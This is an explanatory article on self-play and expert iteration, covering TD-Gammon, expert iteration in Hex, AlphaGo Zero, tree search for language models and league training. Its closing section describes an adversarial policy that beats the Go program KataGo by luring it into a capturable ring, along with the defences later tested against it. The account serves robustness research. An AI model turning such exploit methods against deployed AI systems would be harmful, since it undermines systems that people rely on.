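# Self-play and expert iteration as sources of new training information for AI systems

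## What a fixed dataset gives a model, and what self-generated data adds

Self-play and expert iteration train an AI system on data it produces itself. In self-play, a program learns by interacting with copies or earlier versions of itself, usually as opponents in a game. In expert iteration, a program uses extra computation to find better moves or answers than it would give immediately, trains itself to give the better ones immediately, and then repeats both steps. The two methods were developed in board games, where a computer can play far more games than any person and the rules determine who won. Developers now use closely related methods on language models, mostly for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer.

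### Two ways of learning

A language model starts with a corpus, a large fixed body of mostly human-written text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, give 0.8 English words per token as a rule of thumb. The model reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Training compares those probabilities with the token that did come next, and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it) so that this token would have scored higher. In the notation of Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, the aim is to make the following quantity as small as possible, averaged over every position in the corpus:

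$$-\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\theta$ stands for the parameters. The penalty is zero if the model gave the true token a probability of 1, about 0.7 if it gave 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gave 0.01. Predicting text well requires grammar, many facts and some ability to follow an argument, so a model trained on trillions of tokens learns a good deal of each. A model at the end of this stage, before any reinforcement learning, is called a base model.

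In reinforcement learning, the learner observes a situation, acts, and receives a reward, a number that measures how well things turned out. It isn't told the right answer. Its policy is the part of the system that assigns a probability to each possible move or answer, and training shifts the policy towards whatever earned more reward. The reward often arrives late. A game of sixty moves has a single result, for example, and the learner has to work out which moves helped and which hurt. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes this as the hard part of reinforcement learning and a main reason it had produced few practical successes by then.

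A corpus stays the same whatever the model does, but in reinforcement learning the policy's choices determine which situations come up next, so an improved policy trains on different data from the policy it replaced.

### Noughts and crosses, learned twice

Suppose X opens in the top-left corner. Every reply except the centre loses against correct play. If O takes the opposite corner, for example, X takes the top-right corner and threatens to complete the top row. O has to block in the middle of that row. X then takes the bottom-left corner and threatens to complete two lines, and O can block only one of them.

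A program that learns from a thousand recorded games between schoolchildren would be the counterpart of a base model. In this position, half the children playing O took the opposite corner, and three in ten took the centre. Training the program to predict their moves pulls its policy towards those proportions, because matching them minimises the penalty. The program will then make mistakes about as often as the children did. Further passes over the same games won't help. Always playing the likeliest move won't help either, because the most common reply in the record is a mistake.

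In a minimal example of self-play, the same program plays both sides, with a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It also needs a verifier to decide whether an output is correct, and here the three-in-a-row rule is enough. At first the program playing X often misses the winning line, so O's corner reply goes unpunished. Once X starts to find that line, the corner reply repeatedly earns −1, and training shifts O's probability to the centre. The program's own games therefore contain a correction that may be absent from the children's games.

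Expert iteration adds a tree search before each move, in which the program looks ahead through possible sequences of moves. Here, looking six moves ahead is enough to show that the corner reply loses. The program records the move that the search favoured, and training teaches the policy to imitate those records. The new policy might give the centre a 90% probability without any search, and the next round of search starts from this stronger player. With a language model, the extra computation often consists of generating many answers to one problem and keeping those that pass a check.

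### Where a fixed corpus falls short

Experts also share mistakes. Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, wrote that over the previous twenty years backgammon players had substantially revised how they judged positions, and now thought many of their once near-unanimous beliefs were wrong. A program trained on the older games would have learned those errors. His earlier program, Neurogammon, trained on a database of expert games. It won the backgammon event at the 1989 International Computer Olympiad but played only at what he called a strong intermediate level, well below the best human players.

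A model trained on text can combine what many writers knew, and may therefore contain more knowledge than any one of them had. But a corpus holds few demonstrations of skill beyond what people have reached, and training a model to predict text doesn't reward it for surpassing that level.

The supply of text is also finite. *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 forecast by the research group Epoch AI, estimates the stock of public human-written text at between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup> tokens. The largest training runs could use all of it before 2030 if current trends continue, according to the forecast. Leading models already train on tens of trillions of tokens, according to Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*.

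Forecasts of this kind have been pushed back before. In *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) expected high-quality text to run out before 2026. Two years later, Villalobos and colleagues estimated the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and moved the date to between 2026 and 2032. They revised the forecast because of two findings. Carefully filtered web pages turned out to train models better than books and scientific papers, which raised the estimate of high-quality text fivefold. Models could also be trained on the same text several times with little loss, which increased the effective stock by another factor of two to five. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives only about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens of high-quality text, close to the 2022 estimate, so much of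 the disagreement is probably about what counts as high-quality.

The date when the stock of text runs out also depends on how much text companies use to train small models. Small models cost less to run than large ones, so companies often train them on more text than would be optimal if training were the only expense. In the 2024 projection, a fivefold excess would use up the stock by 2027, and a hundredfold excess by 2025.

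*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) recounts a 2023 finding by Muennighoff and colleagues that training on the same text up to four times works nearly as well as training on new text, but that the gains from extra computation then fall quickly. Xu and colleagues got somewhat more out of a fixed text by having models predict each passage a second time with random tokens hidden, and estimated the benefit as equal to having about 1.3 times as much text. They also found that a shortage of text hurts larger models more than smaller ones, so increasing model size may not make up for missing data. Their models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, far fewer than commercial models, and the same numbers may not hold at the frontier.

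Stanford HAI finds no definitive evidence that model-written text can make up for a shortage of real text in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text, though mixing the two can speed up training. Self-generated data looks more promising where a computer can tell good output from bad. In mathematics and programming, for example, models can make training data by proposing solutions and checking whether they are correct, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Without that check, a model would only produce more examples like those it was trained on.

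### Checkers and backgammon

The idea of learning from self-play is nearly as old as AI research. Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, reported that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine play, to play checkers better than the person who wrote its program. Samuel gave the program the rules, a sense of direction, and a list of board features that might matter, but didn't specify how much each one mattered or whether it was good or bad. The program tuned the features' weights by playing against a stable copy of itself.

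By 1967, Samuel had gone back to human games to improve his checkers program. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* presented a new way of scoring positions and an improved procedure for learning from book games. Samuel thought the result much superior to the earlier method, but the program still could not outplay checkers masters.

Tesauro's TD-Gammon came closer. Backgammon is a race between two sets of checkers, with dice, in which a player can hit a lone enemy checker and send it back to the start. The dice make deep search impractical, because each turn branches into several hundred possibilities, so a program needs good judgment of positions. TD-Gammon was a small neural network that took in a position and estimated the chances of each result. It chose moves for both sides by picking whichever led to the best estimate, and after every move it corrected its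 weights $w$ by this rule:

$$w_{t+1}-w_t=\alpha\,(Y_{t+1}-Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k$$

$Y_t$ is the network's estimate at move $t$, and $\alpha$ is a small number that sets the size of the correction. The difference in brackets is the change in the estimate from one move to the next. If the position looks better one move later, the earlier estimate was too low, and the rule raises it. The gradient $\nabla_w Y_k$ gives the direction in which to change the weights, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how far back in the game the correction reaches. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces $Y_{t+1}$. This result is the only information from outside the network about whether its estimates were right. Over many games, the updates carry that information back to earlier and earlier positions.

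The network started with random weights, so it played at random. Its first games could last thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in ordinary human play. Within a few thousand games it had learned to hit the opponent's pieces and to play safe, and it learned subtler ideas after tens of thousands. A version given only the raw board position matched Neurogammon after 200,000 games, without training on any human games.

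To surpass Neurogammon, Tesauro gave the new program the features he had designed by hand for the older one, so the strongest versions relied partly on human knowledge. Later versions also looked one move further ahead. By 1993 the program had played 1.5 million games against itself, and it lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point. Forty games are too few to prove much in a game that uses dice, but Robertie judged the program to be within a few hundredths of a point per game of the best human players, and thought it had improved on their strategies in at least a few cases.

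TD-Gammon changed how people play some opening rolls in backgammon. With a 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1, experts had long moved a checker from their 6-point to their 5-point. This play, called slotting, risks a hit for the chance of a strong position. TD-Gammon estimated that a quieter move at the back of the board was better. Tournament players tried that move and did well, and within a few years slotting had disappeared from tournament play, although it came back for the 2-1 in 2006.

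### The loop

Samuel's program, TD-Gammon and current language models share a cycle of four steps.

1. Propose: something supplies a task, such as an opening position, a mathematics problem or a program to write.
2. Attempt: the policy tries the task, perhaps many times over or with the help of search.
3. Check: a verifier turns the outcome into a reward.
4. Train: an update makes the better attempts more probable, and the cycle starts again with the new policy.

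Systems differ in what they use for each step. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at Go and chess, use tree search for the second step. In most language model training, people or fixed collections supply the tasks. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model for nearly everything. The model writes a small game or exercise as a computer program, including the code that scores it, and then plays it. Both the writing and the playing train the same parameters.

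It isn't obvious what such a cycle can teach. Besides the rules of backgammon, which fit on a page, the strongest versions of TD-Gammon had only Tesauro's hand-designed features and the results of their own games to go on, yet tournament players learned opening moves from the program. For language models, Epoch AI cites an estimate that reasoning training for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used tens of millions of tokens of human-made material with checkable answers and generated trillions of tokens from it. How much a system can learn this way depends on how much of that output is new, and in what sense.

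An open safety question is whether using more computing power to train on self-generated data brings dangers that using the same power for a larger model and more human text would not. Predicting human text keeps a model fairly close to what people have written, including its faults. Training on self-generated data weakens that constraint, so the model's behavior depends more on the tasks and the verifier. Capabilities can also improve quickly. Epoch AI credits reinforcement learning with breakthrough results on several benchmarks and concedes that such jumps are hard to forecast from past trends.

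## How search turns computing time into better training targets

A program can look ahead to the end of the game in noughts and crosses, but chess and Go have far too many continuations, so it can examine only a few and needs some way to choose them. A policy trained on earlier searches can make that choice, which makes the next search stronger. Two groups arrived at this loop independently in 2017. Anthony, Tian and Barber at University College London named it expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) and tested it on the board game Hex. The AI company DeepMind used it to build AlphaGo Zero.

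### The expert and the apprentice

In ordinary imitation learning, an apprentice program learns to copy an expert, such as a strong human player, and the expert never gets any better. Anthony and colleagues used a tree search as the expert and rebuilt it after every round. Their apprentice is a neural network that proposes a move in a single fast pass. Round $i$ has four steps:

1. The current apprentice $\hat\pi_{i-1}$ plays against itself, and the program samples a set of positions $S_i$ from those games.
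2. The current expert $\pi^*_{i-1}$ searches each position $s$ and labels it with a target, such as the move it would play.
3. Training on these pairs of positions and targets produces a new apprentice $\hat\pi_i$.
4. The new apprentice goes inside the search and guides it, which gives a new expert $\pi^*_i$.

A search finds a good move for one position, and its result applies only there. The apprentice network learns from many such results and generalises to positions that no search has examined. The searched positions come from the apprentice's own games, so the training targets cover the kinds of situation it gets into.

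### Choosing where to look

The expert uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations through repeated simulations. Each simulation starts at the current position, follows moves down the tree, and adds a new position at the end. In the simplest version it then plays random moves until the game finishes. The result updates the statistics of every move along the path. At each position $s$ on the way down, the simulation takes the move $a$ with the highest score:

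$$\text{score}(a)=\bar r_a+k\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_a}}$$

Here $n$ counts the simulations that have passed through the position, $n_a$ counts those that took move $a$, and $\bar r_a$ is their average result so far. The second term is a bonus for moves the search has rarely tried, and the constant $k$ sets its size. Most simulations go through promising moves, and the program plays the most visited move when the search ends.

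The apprentice enters through one more bonus:

$$w\,\frac{\hat\pi(a\mid s)}{n_a+1}$$

This term starts large for moves to which the apprentice gives a high probability, and shrinks as the search visits a move more often. The apprentice therefore guides the early simulations, but their results can later outweigh its probabilities. Anthony and colleagues set the weight $w$ to 100.

### The Hex experiments

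In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells. One tries to connect the north and south edges, and the other tries to connect the east and west edges. Exactly one of them succeeds. Anthony and colleagues used a 9×9 board and 10,000 simulations per move.

They first compared two kinds of target. A chosen-move target records only the most visited move $a^*$, with the penalty

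$$L_{\text{move}}=-\log \pi(a^*\mid s)$$

A visit-count target records how the search divided its simulations among all the moves:

$$L_{\text{visits}}=-\sum_a \frac{n_a}{n}\log \pi(a\mid s)$$

Suppose one move received 5,100 visits and another 4,900. The chosen-move target treats the second move the same as a blunder, but the visit counts show that the two were nearly equal. After training on 100,000 positions, the two networks predicted the search's move about equally well, with error rates of 47.0% and 47.7%, but the visit-count network was 50±13 Elo points stronger. On the Elo rating scale, a 50-point lead corresponds to winning about 57% of games.

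Training on another 300,000 labelled positions, sampled from the apprentice's own play, added 120 Elo. The network then won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned to imitate, so with a single pass it now played about as well as the search did with 10,000 plain simulations.

The researchers then used this network to guide the search. The guided search won 97% of games against the plain search. The network made each simulation take twice as long, but doubling the number of plain simulations gave a win rate of only 56%, so the guidance improved play far more than the extra time alone would have.

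Expert iteration also learned faster than REINFORCE and produced stronger policies. REINFORCE is a standard reinforcement learning method that adjusts the policy from the results of whole games, without search. Anthony and colleagues attribute expert iteration's steady progress to its search, which considers several replies to each move and so keeps the policy from adapting too closely to its current opponent. They later added a second output to the network, an estimate of the chance of winning, which improved the expert further. In the long training runs, later apprentices playing without search comfortably beat earlier experts.

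The final program started with no knowledge of Hex beyond the rules. With 10,000 simulations a move, it won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program with hand-written methods for proving that some moves are inferior. It won 59.3% when MoHex had 100,000 simulations. MoHex 2.0, which is about 250 Elo stronger than version 1.0 on an 11×11 board, was not available for a match, so these results don't establish that the new program was the best in the world.

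### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

Earlier versions of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo started by learning to predict the moves of human experts. AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe, started from random weights and the rules of Go. Its single network $f_\theta$ takes in a position $s$ and produces two outputs, $(\mathbf p, v)=f_\theta(s)$. The vector $\mathbf p$ holds a probability for each move, and $v$ estimates the result of the game. This estimate takes the place of random play to the end of the game. Each simulation follows the move with the highest $Q(s,a)+U(s,a)$, where $Q$ is the average value of the positions reached through that move and

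$$U(s,a)=c_{\text{puct}}\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

$P(s,a)$ is the network's probability for the move, known as its prior, $N$ counts visits, and $c_{\text{puct}}$ sets the amount of exploration. The visit counts at the root of the tree become the target $\boldsymbol\pi$. Once the game is over, the rules supply its result $z$, and training minimises

$$l=(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol\pi^{\top}\log \mathbf p+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

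The first term pulls the value estimate towards the actual result. The second, the same visit-count penalty as in Hex, pulls the policy towards the search. The third, called regularisation, penalises large weights so that the network doesn't just memorise its data.

AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games, with 1,600 simulations per move. AlphaGo Zero then beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, by 100 games to 0. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master. AlphaGo Master used the same algorithm but had also learned from human games, and it had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online.

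Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first 24 hours of training. This comparison is direct evidence that training on search targets can take a policy beyond the level of human examples.

AlphaZero applied nearly the same algorithm to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, with 800 simulations a move during training. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, report these results:

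| Game | Training time | Self-play games | Opponent | Result over 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |
| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | AlphaGo Zero, three-day version | 60 wins, 40 losses |

Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs in chess and shogi. In the journal version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (December 2018), Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported a longer chess match in which AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6 of 1,000 games against Stockfish. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million, so AlphaZero's strength came largely from choosing well which positions to examine. Matches against programs don't reveal every weakness, though, and people later found some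 in strong Go programs that an opponent could exploit.

Although training times were short, the DeepMind runs used an enormous amount of computing, most of it to produce better targets. In the 2017 runs, 5,000 of DeepMind's specialised chips generated games and only 64 trained the network; the 2018 version lists 16 for training. The training chips were of a newer generation, so these counts give only a rough idea of how the work was divided. Generating games took more computing because labelling one position takes 800 simulations, nearly all of which run the network, while training on that position once takes only about as much computing as three runs. Anthony and colleagues likewise spent most of their computing time making datasets.

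### One position worked through

Suppose the network gives three moves, A, B and C, prior probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The first 100 of 800 simulations happen to follow the prior, with 60, 30 and 10 visits. The average values come out at 0.10 for A, 0.17 for B and 0.12 for C, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. With $c_{\text{puct}}=1$, the scores for the next simulation are:

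- A: $0.10+0.60\times 10/61\approx 0.198$
- B: $0.17+0.30\times 10/31\approx 0.267$
- C: $0.12+0.10\times 10/11\approx 0.211$

The search sends this simulation to B and keeps choosing B until its bonus has shrunk enough for the other moves' scores to match. If the averages stayed the same, the three scores would all be near 0.185 by the end of the search, with roughly 200 visits to A, 560 to B and 40 to C.

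Dividing by 800 gives the target (0.25, 0.70, 0.05). The distance from the prior to this target, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the size of the correction:

$$0.25\ln\frac{0.25}{0.60}+0.70\ln\frac{0.70}{0.30}+0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.10}\approx 0.34\ \text{nats}$$

A nat is about 1.44 bits, so this search corrected the policy by roughly half a bit. The policy term of the loss starts at about 1.09 here, and training can lower it by at most the same 0.34 nats, to 0.75, when the network's probabilities match the target exactly. In later searches of similar positions, B starts with a higher prior, and more of the 800 simulations explore what happens after B.

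### When search no longer beats the policy

If the visit counts match the prior, the policy has nothing more to learn from the search. Anthony and colleagues describe the gap between apprentice and expert as an upper limit on what the apprentice can gain in one round. In noughts and crosses the gap closes because both play perfectly, but in a harder game it can close while both still make mistakes, for example because the value estimates are poor or a refutation lies deeper than the search reaches.

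The search can also miss a good move. Suppose the position above had a fourth move with a prior of 0.0001 and a starting value of zero. After 800 simulations its score would still be only about 0.003, so the search would never try it. AlphaGo Zero reduces this risk by mixing random noise into the priors at the root, with a weight of 25%. Running more simulations can also help. The results of finished games can help too, because they keep correcting the value estimates after the policy and search agree, and better estimates may lead the search to different moves.

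A search can be worse than the policy that guides it, and imitating it then makes the policy worse. As a safeguard, AlphaGo Zero used a new network to generate games only if it won more than 55% of 400 test games against the best network so far. AlphaZero dropped this test, and Anthony and colleagues found that they didn't need one for Hex.

After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero still played far better with search than without it. The full program had a rating of 5,185 Elo, while its network playing without search had a rating of 3,055. Part of this gap may be impossible for any policy network to close, since a network of fixed size can't store the outcome of every search it might run.

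### MuZero: searching without the rules

A search requires a way to work out what position each move leads to. AlphaZero used the rules of the game for this. MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2020, learns a model that predicts the consequences of moves, and searches using that model. This made the method usable for video games, where the program isn't given the rules. MuZero still trains on real games and their results, so the learned model replaces the rules within the search but doesn't determine who won.

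### Why tree search was hard to carry over to language models

A language model's reasoning can also form a tree, with the problem at the root and a piece of reasoning added at each branch. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey, usually treats one sentence as a move. Using sentences instead of single tokens makes the tree shallower, but each position then has many more possible moves, as *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026) points out. A chess position typically has a few dozen legal moves, while the number of possible next sentences is astronomical.

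DeepSeek tried tree search early in its work on R1 and abandoned it. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives two reasons. DeepSeek limited how far the search could expand each position to keep the tree manageable, which could leave the model stuck on a mediocre line of reasoning. It also had trouble training a good enough value model, the counterpart of AlphaZero's $v$. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that partial reasoning is hard to score because a model may later revise or contradict what it has written. A chess position, by contrast, contains nearly everything that matters for the rest of the game.

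Without a value model, the search can complete each partial solution many times and count the successes, but this is expensive. In an experiment reported in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), building one search tree for a single mathematics problem used up to 20 million tokens, cost about $100 and could take half an hour. By comparison, AlphaZero ran its 800 simulations for a chess move in 40 milliseconds.

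More search doesn't reliably give better answers. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* found that the accuracy of AlphaZero-style search fell beyond a moderate number of simulations, on both school mathematics problems and a number puzzle. Expert iteration relies on the search giving better answers than the policy, so a search that gets worse with extra computing is a poor source of training targets.

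Visit counts are another problem. *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) warned that language offers so many possible moves that the counts might be too sparse to train on. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, add that differently worded sentences can express the same idea. Standard search counts visits to each wording separately, so it treats an idea it has already explored at length as new whenever the model rephrases it. In a simplified mathematical model, if every inferior idea has $m$ wordings, the search eventually loses $m$ times as much reward on inferior ideas as it would if the wordings shared a count.

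Zhang and colleagues trained two small models on mathematics problems, with standard tree search or with plain sampling of complete answers, and tested them on five sets of competition problems. Without search at test time, the models trained with tree search scored only 0.7 and 1.3 percentage points higher than those trained with plain sampling. Adding search at test time lowered the score of one model, Qwen3-4B, from 30.5% to 27.4% before reinforcement learning, but raised it from 52.0% to 59.7% after reinforcement learning with plain sampling. Search may therefore improve on a policy only when the policy is already fairly good.

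The remedy is a small extra network that estimates how familiar a piece of reasoning is, so that similar ideas share counts. Using it in both training and testing raised scores by 5.0 and 4.4 points over standard tree search. Most of the gain came from better search at test time, since without any search the newly trained policies were ahead by only 1.9 and 0.7 points.

*DeepSearch* (2025) built tree search into the reinforcement learning of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and found that this used computing time more efficiently than extending ordinary training, where gains had become marginal. A simpler and more common approach is to sample many complete answers and filter them, without tree search.

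### Self-play search distillation

In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) ran the search in board games, where it works well, instead of searching through language. They then turned the search records into text for language models to learn from.

Small networks of the MuZero family first learned Connect4, Domineering, Simplified Othello and Tic-Tac-Chess by self-play. These networks then served as teachers, playing both sides from randomised openings with 50 simulations per move. For each position, the program recorded the chosen move, the visit counts, the value estimates and some of the continuations. It then checked each record by replaying it under the rules of the game, and discarded any whose chosen move or position failed.

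The program then turned each record into a short explanation of the chosen move, often with the most visited alternative and a likely reply by the opponent. It left out the visit counts and values, and mentioned a win or loss only if the replay had reached one. A fifth of the 15,600 examples were simpler questions about the board, such as which moves were legal.

On-policy self-distillation worked better than training a model to reproduce the explanations word for word. In this method, the student model receives only the position and generates its own answer. A frozen teacher model receives both the position and the explanation derived from the search, and assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at each point in the student's answer. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, so the student gets guidance on the text it produces.

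With this method, the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.1 to 36.6, although the training examples contained only board games. Its win rate in games it had not trained on rose from 15% to 45%.

Search accounts for only part of this improvement. Molfetta and colleagues ran a control in which the moves and explanations came from a simple rule-based player without search. The control reached 33.9 in mathematics and a 35% win rate, so it produced nearly four-fifths of the mathematics gain. Much of the improvement probably came from practice at following instructions, keeping track of a situation and answering in the required form, which base models often do badly.

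The other models gained little or nothing in mathematics. Qwen3-8B rose from 48.3 to 51.4 with extended reasoning off, compared with 51.0 for the control, and barely changed with extended reasoning on. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 19.5 to 19.2.

The method also keeps the game-playing teachers fixed. It never feeds the improved language model back into the search to produce better targets for a second round, which is the step that made expert iteration powerful in Hex and Go.

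## What playing against oneself adds, and what it misses

AlphaZero's training data came from both a search that improved on each move and an opponent exactly as strong as itself. Early versions of TD-Gammon used almost no search, yet such an opponent and a scoring rule were enough for them to match Neurogammon.

### An opponent of equal strength

A game teaches a program little if the result was never in doubt. Leaving draws aside, the result of a game that the program wins with probability $p$ carries this many bits of information on average:

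$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The result of a game that either side is equally likely to win carries one bit of information. When the program wins 99% of the time, each result carries about 0.08 bits, so about twelve of these games provide as much information as one even game. A beginner facing a grandmaster has the same problem, because it loses whatever it tries and the results don't separate its better moves from its worse ones.

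Playing against a copy of itself keeps a program's chances of winning close to even throughout training, and the difficulty rises without anyone having to plan it. Once the program has learned both to punish a mistake and to avoid it, as with the corner reply in noughts and crosses, it has to find a subtler way to win. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) cites a simulated game of hide-and-seek in which both sides developed one new strategy after another in response to each other.

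### Rock-paper-scissors

A system that beats its previous version has made real progress if strength is transitive, meaning that A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C. Each new winner then beats all the earlier versions too.

The moves in rock-paper-scissors can't be ranked from weakest to strongest. Suppose a program starts with rock and always trains the best reply to its latest version. It moves to paper, then scissors, then back to rock, and repeats the cycle forever. Every version beats the one before it in every game, so the training record looks excellent, but the program never improves.

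Fictitious play, which the mathematician George Brown described in 1951, differs only in that the program finds the best reply to the average of all its past play. In the table below, it starts with rock, and when two replies are equally good, it switches to the one it wasn't already playing.

| Rounds played | Rock, paper, scissors so far | Best reply to that mixture | Average gain from that reply |
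|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Paper | 1 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 0 | Scissors | 1/3 |
| 6 | 1, 2, 3 | Rock | 1/6 |
| 9 | 4, 2, 3 | Paper | 1/9 |
| 12 | 4, 5, 3 | Scissors | 1/12 |

After 300 rounds the counts are 100, 101 and 99, and the best reply gains only 1/300 of a point per game. The mixture is approaching a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. The program's latest move still cycles and only the average converges, so a program that discards its old opponents loses the benefit.

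In a game between two players with exactly opposed interests, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum average result against any opponent.

With neural networks, fictitious play means storing past versions of the network and training against a mixture of them. The poker program in *AlphaExploitem* (2026) plays against a league of strong versions, a set of hand-made flawed players, and a store of its own past versions. The past versions expose it to styles that nobody thought to write by hand. A larger collection takes more computing, and *DiffFP* (2025) notes diminishing returns as it grows. With a limited budget, developers must also stop training each new reply early, which fills the collection with half-trained players.

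### Games of skill and populations of opponents

Most games that people play fall somewhere between a strict ranking of strategies and the pure cycle of rock-paper-scissors. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that these games are shaped like a spinning top. Height represents strength, and width represents the number of strategies at that strength that beat one another in cycles. The bottom is a point because only a few strategies lose to nearly everything. The middle is very wide because mediocre players can have many styles that counter one another. Towards the top there are fewer styles, and skill decides most games.

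Czarnecki and colleagues prove that many games have an enormous number of strategies at middling levels of skill, including long cycles in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. In their construction, two players use their opening moves to tell each other an identity number. Each then looks up in a table which of them is supposed to win, and plays to win or lose accordingly. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a single cycle through all the strategies. Go has room for a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. No sensible player behaves like this, so the proof shows that such cycles exist but not that a learning program will run into them.

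The shape also explains why a population of opponents helps. Suppose strategies fall into layers, where every strategy beats all those in lower layers and cycles occur only within a layer. If the population contains a whole layer, a newcomer that beats every member must come from a higher one. Scissors beats every member of a population made up only of paper, despite being in the same layer, but none of the three beats every member of a population containing rock, paper and scissors. Stronger programs need smaller populations because the layers shrink towards the top, and search or training on human games can let a program start higher up.

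To test this, Czarnecki and colleagues built about 1,000 players for each of several games, mostly by varying the depth and amount of tree search, and recorded who beat whom. A simple learning rule then repeatedly replaced the oldest member of a population with the weakest player that could beat the population on average. Small populations cycled among players, but above a critical population size nearly all runs reached the strongest player. In the Disc game, which theorists designed so that strategies beat each other in a cycle, no population was large enough. The players came from standard search methods, however, so they may not have included odd strategies that only a determined attacker would find.

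### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II is a video game in which two players build economies and armies at the same time, with only a partial view of each other. An early attack can beat a player who invests in growth, and a solid defence can beat the early attack, so plain self-play can easily go round in circles. DeepMind's AlphaStar (2019) first learned to imitate human games and then trained in a league with three kinds of player:

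- Main agents played against themselves and against past members of the league, with more games against the opponents they found hardest.
- Main exploiters trained only to beat the current main agents, and so exposed their weaknesses.
- League exploiters looked for weaknesses shared by the whole league.

The exploiters were meant to expose the main agents, during training, to attacks that copies of themselves would never have tried, so they didn't have to be good all-round players. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the game's top rank, with all three playable races, and ranked above 99.8% of rated human players. Starting from human games also helped, because it gave the league a range of sensible strategies that random play would have been unlikely to find.

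League training reduces weaknesses but does not remove them. In experiments with the fighting game Street Fighter, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that league training and a related population method made programs harder to exploit, but a newly trained attacker still learned to beat each of those programs more than half the time.

### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

If the spinning-top account is right, the best Go programs should be near the narrow tip, where few cycles remain. Wang, Gleave and colleagues found a large cycle in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). They attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does. Their attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo, could query KataGo's network while searching, and trained only on its own moves.

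The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move, enough for superhuman play. Training the attacker took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. Yet the attacker is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs, who lose to professionals, who lose to KataGo.

The attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones and then captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. More search helps only partly. At 10 million simulations per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

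KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with such rings. This stopped the original attacker almost completely, but after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested this defense and two others. One was nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to train. The other was a Go program built on a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to test whether KataGo's convolutional network caused the weakness.

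| Defence | New attacker's win rate | Defender's simulations per move |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded positions, network of December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 |
| Seeded positions, network of May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| Transformer network | 78% | 65,536 |

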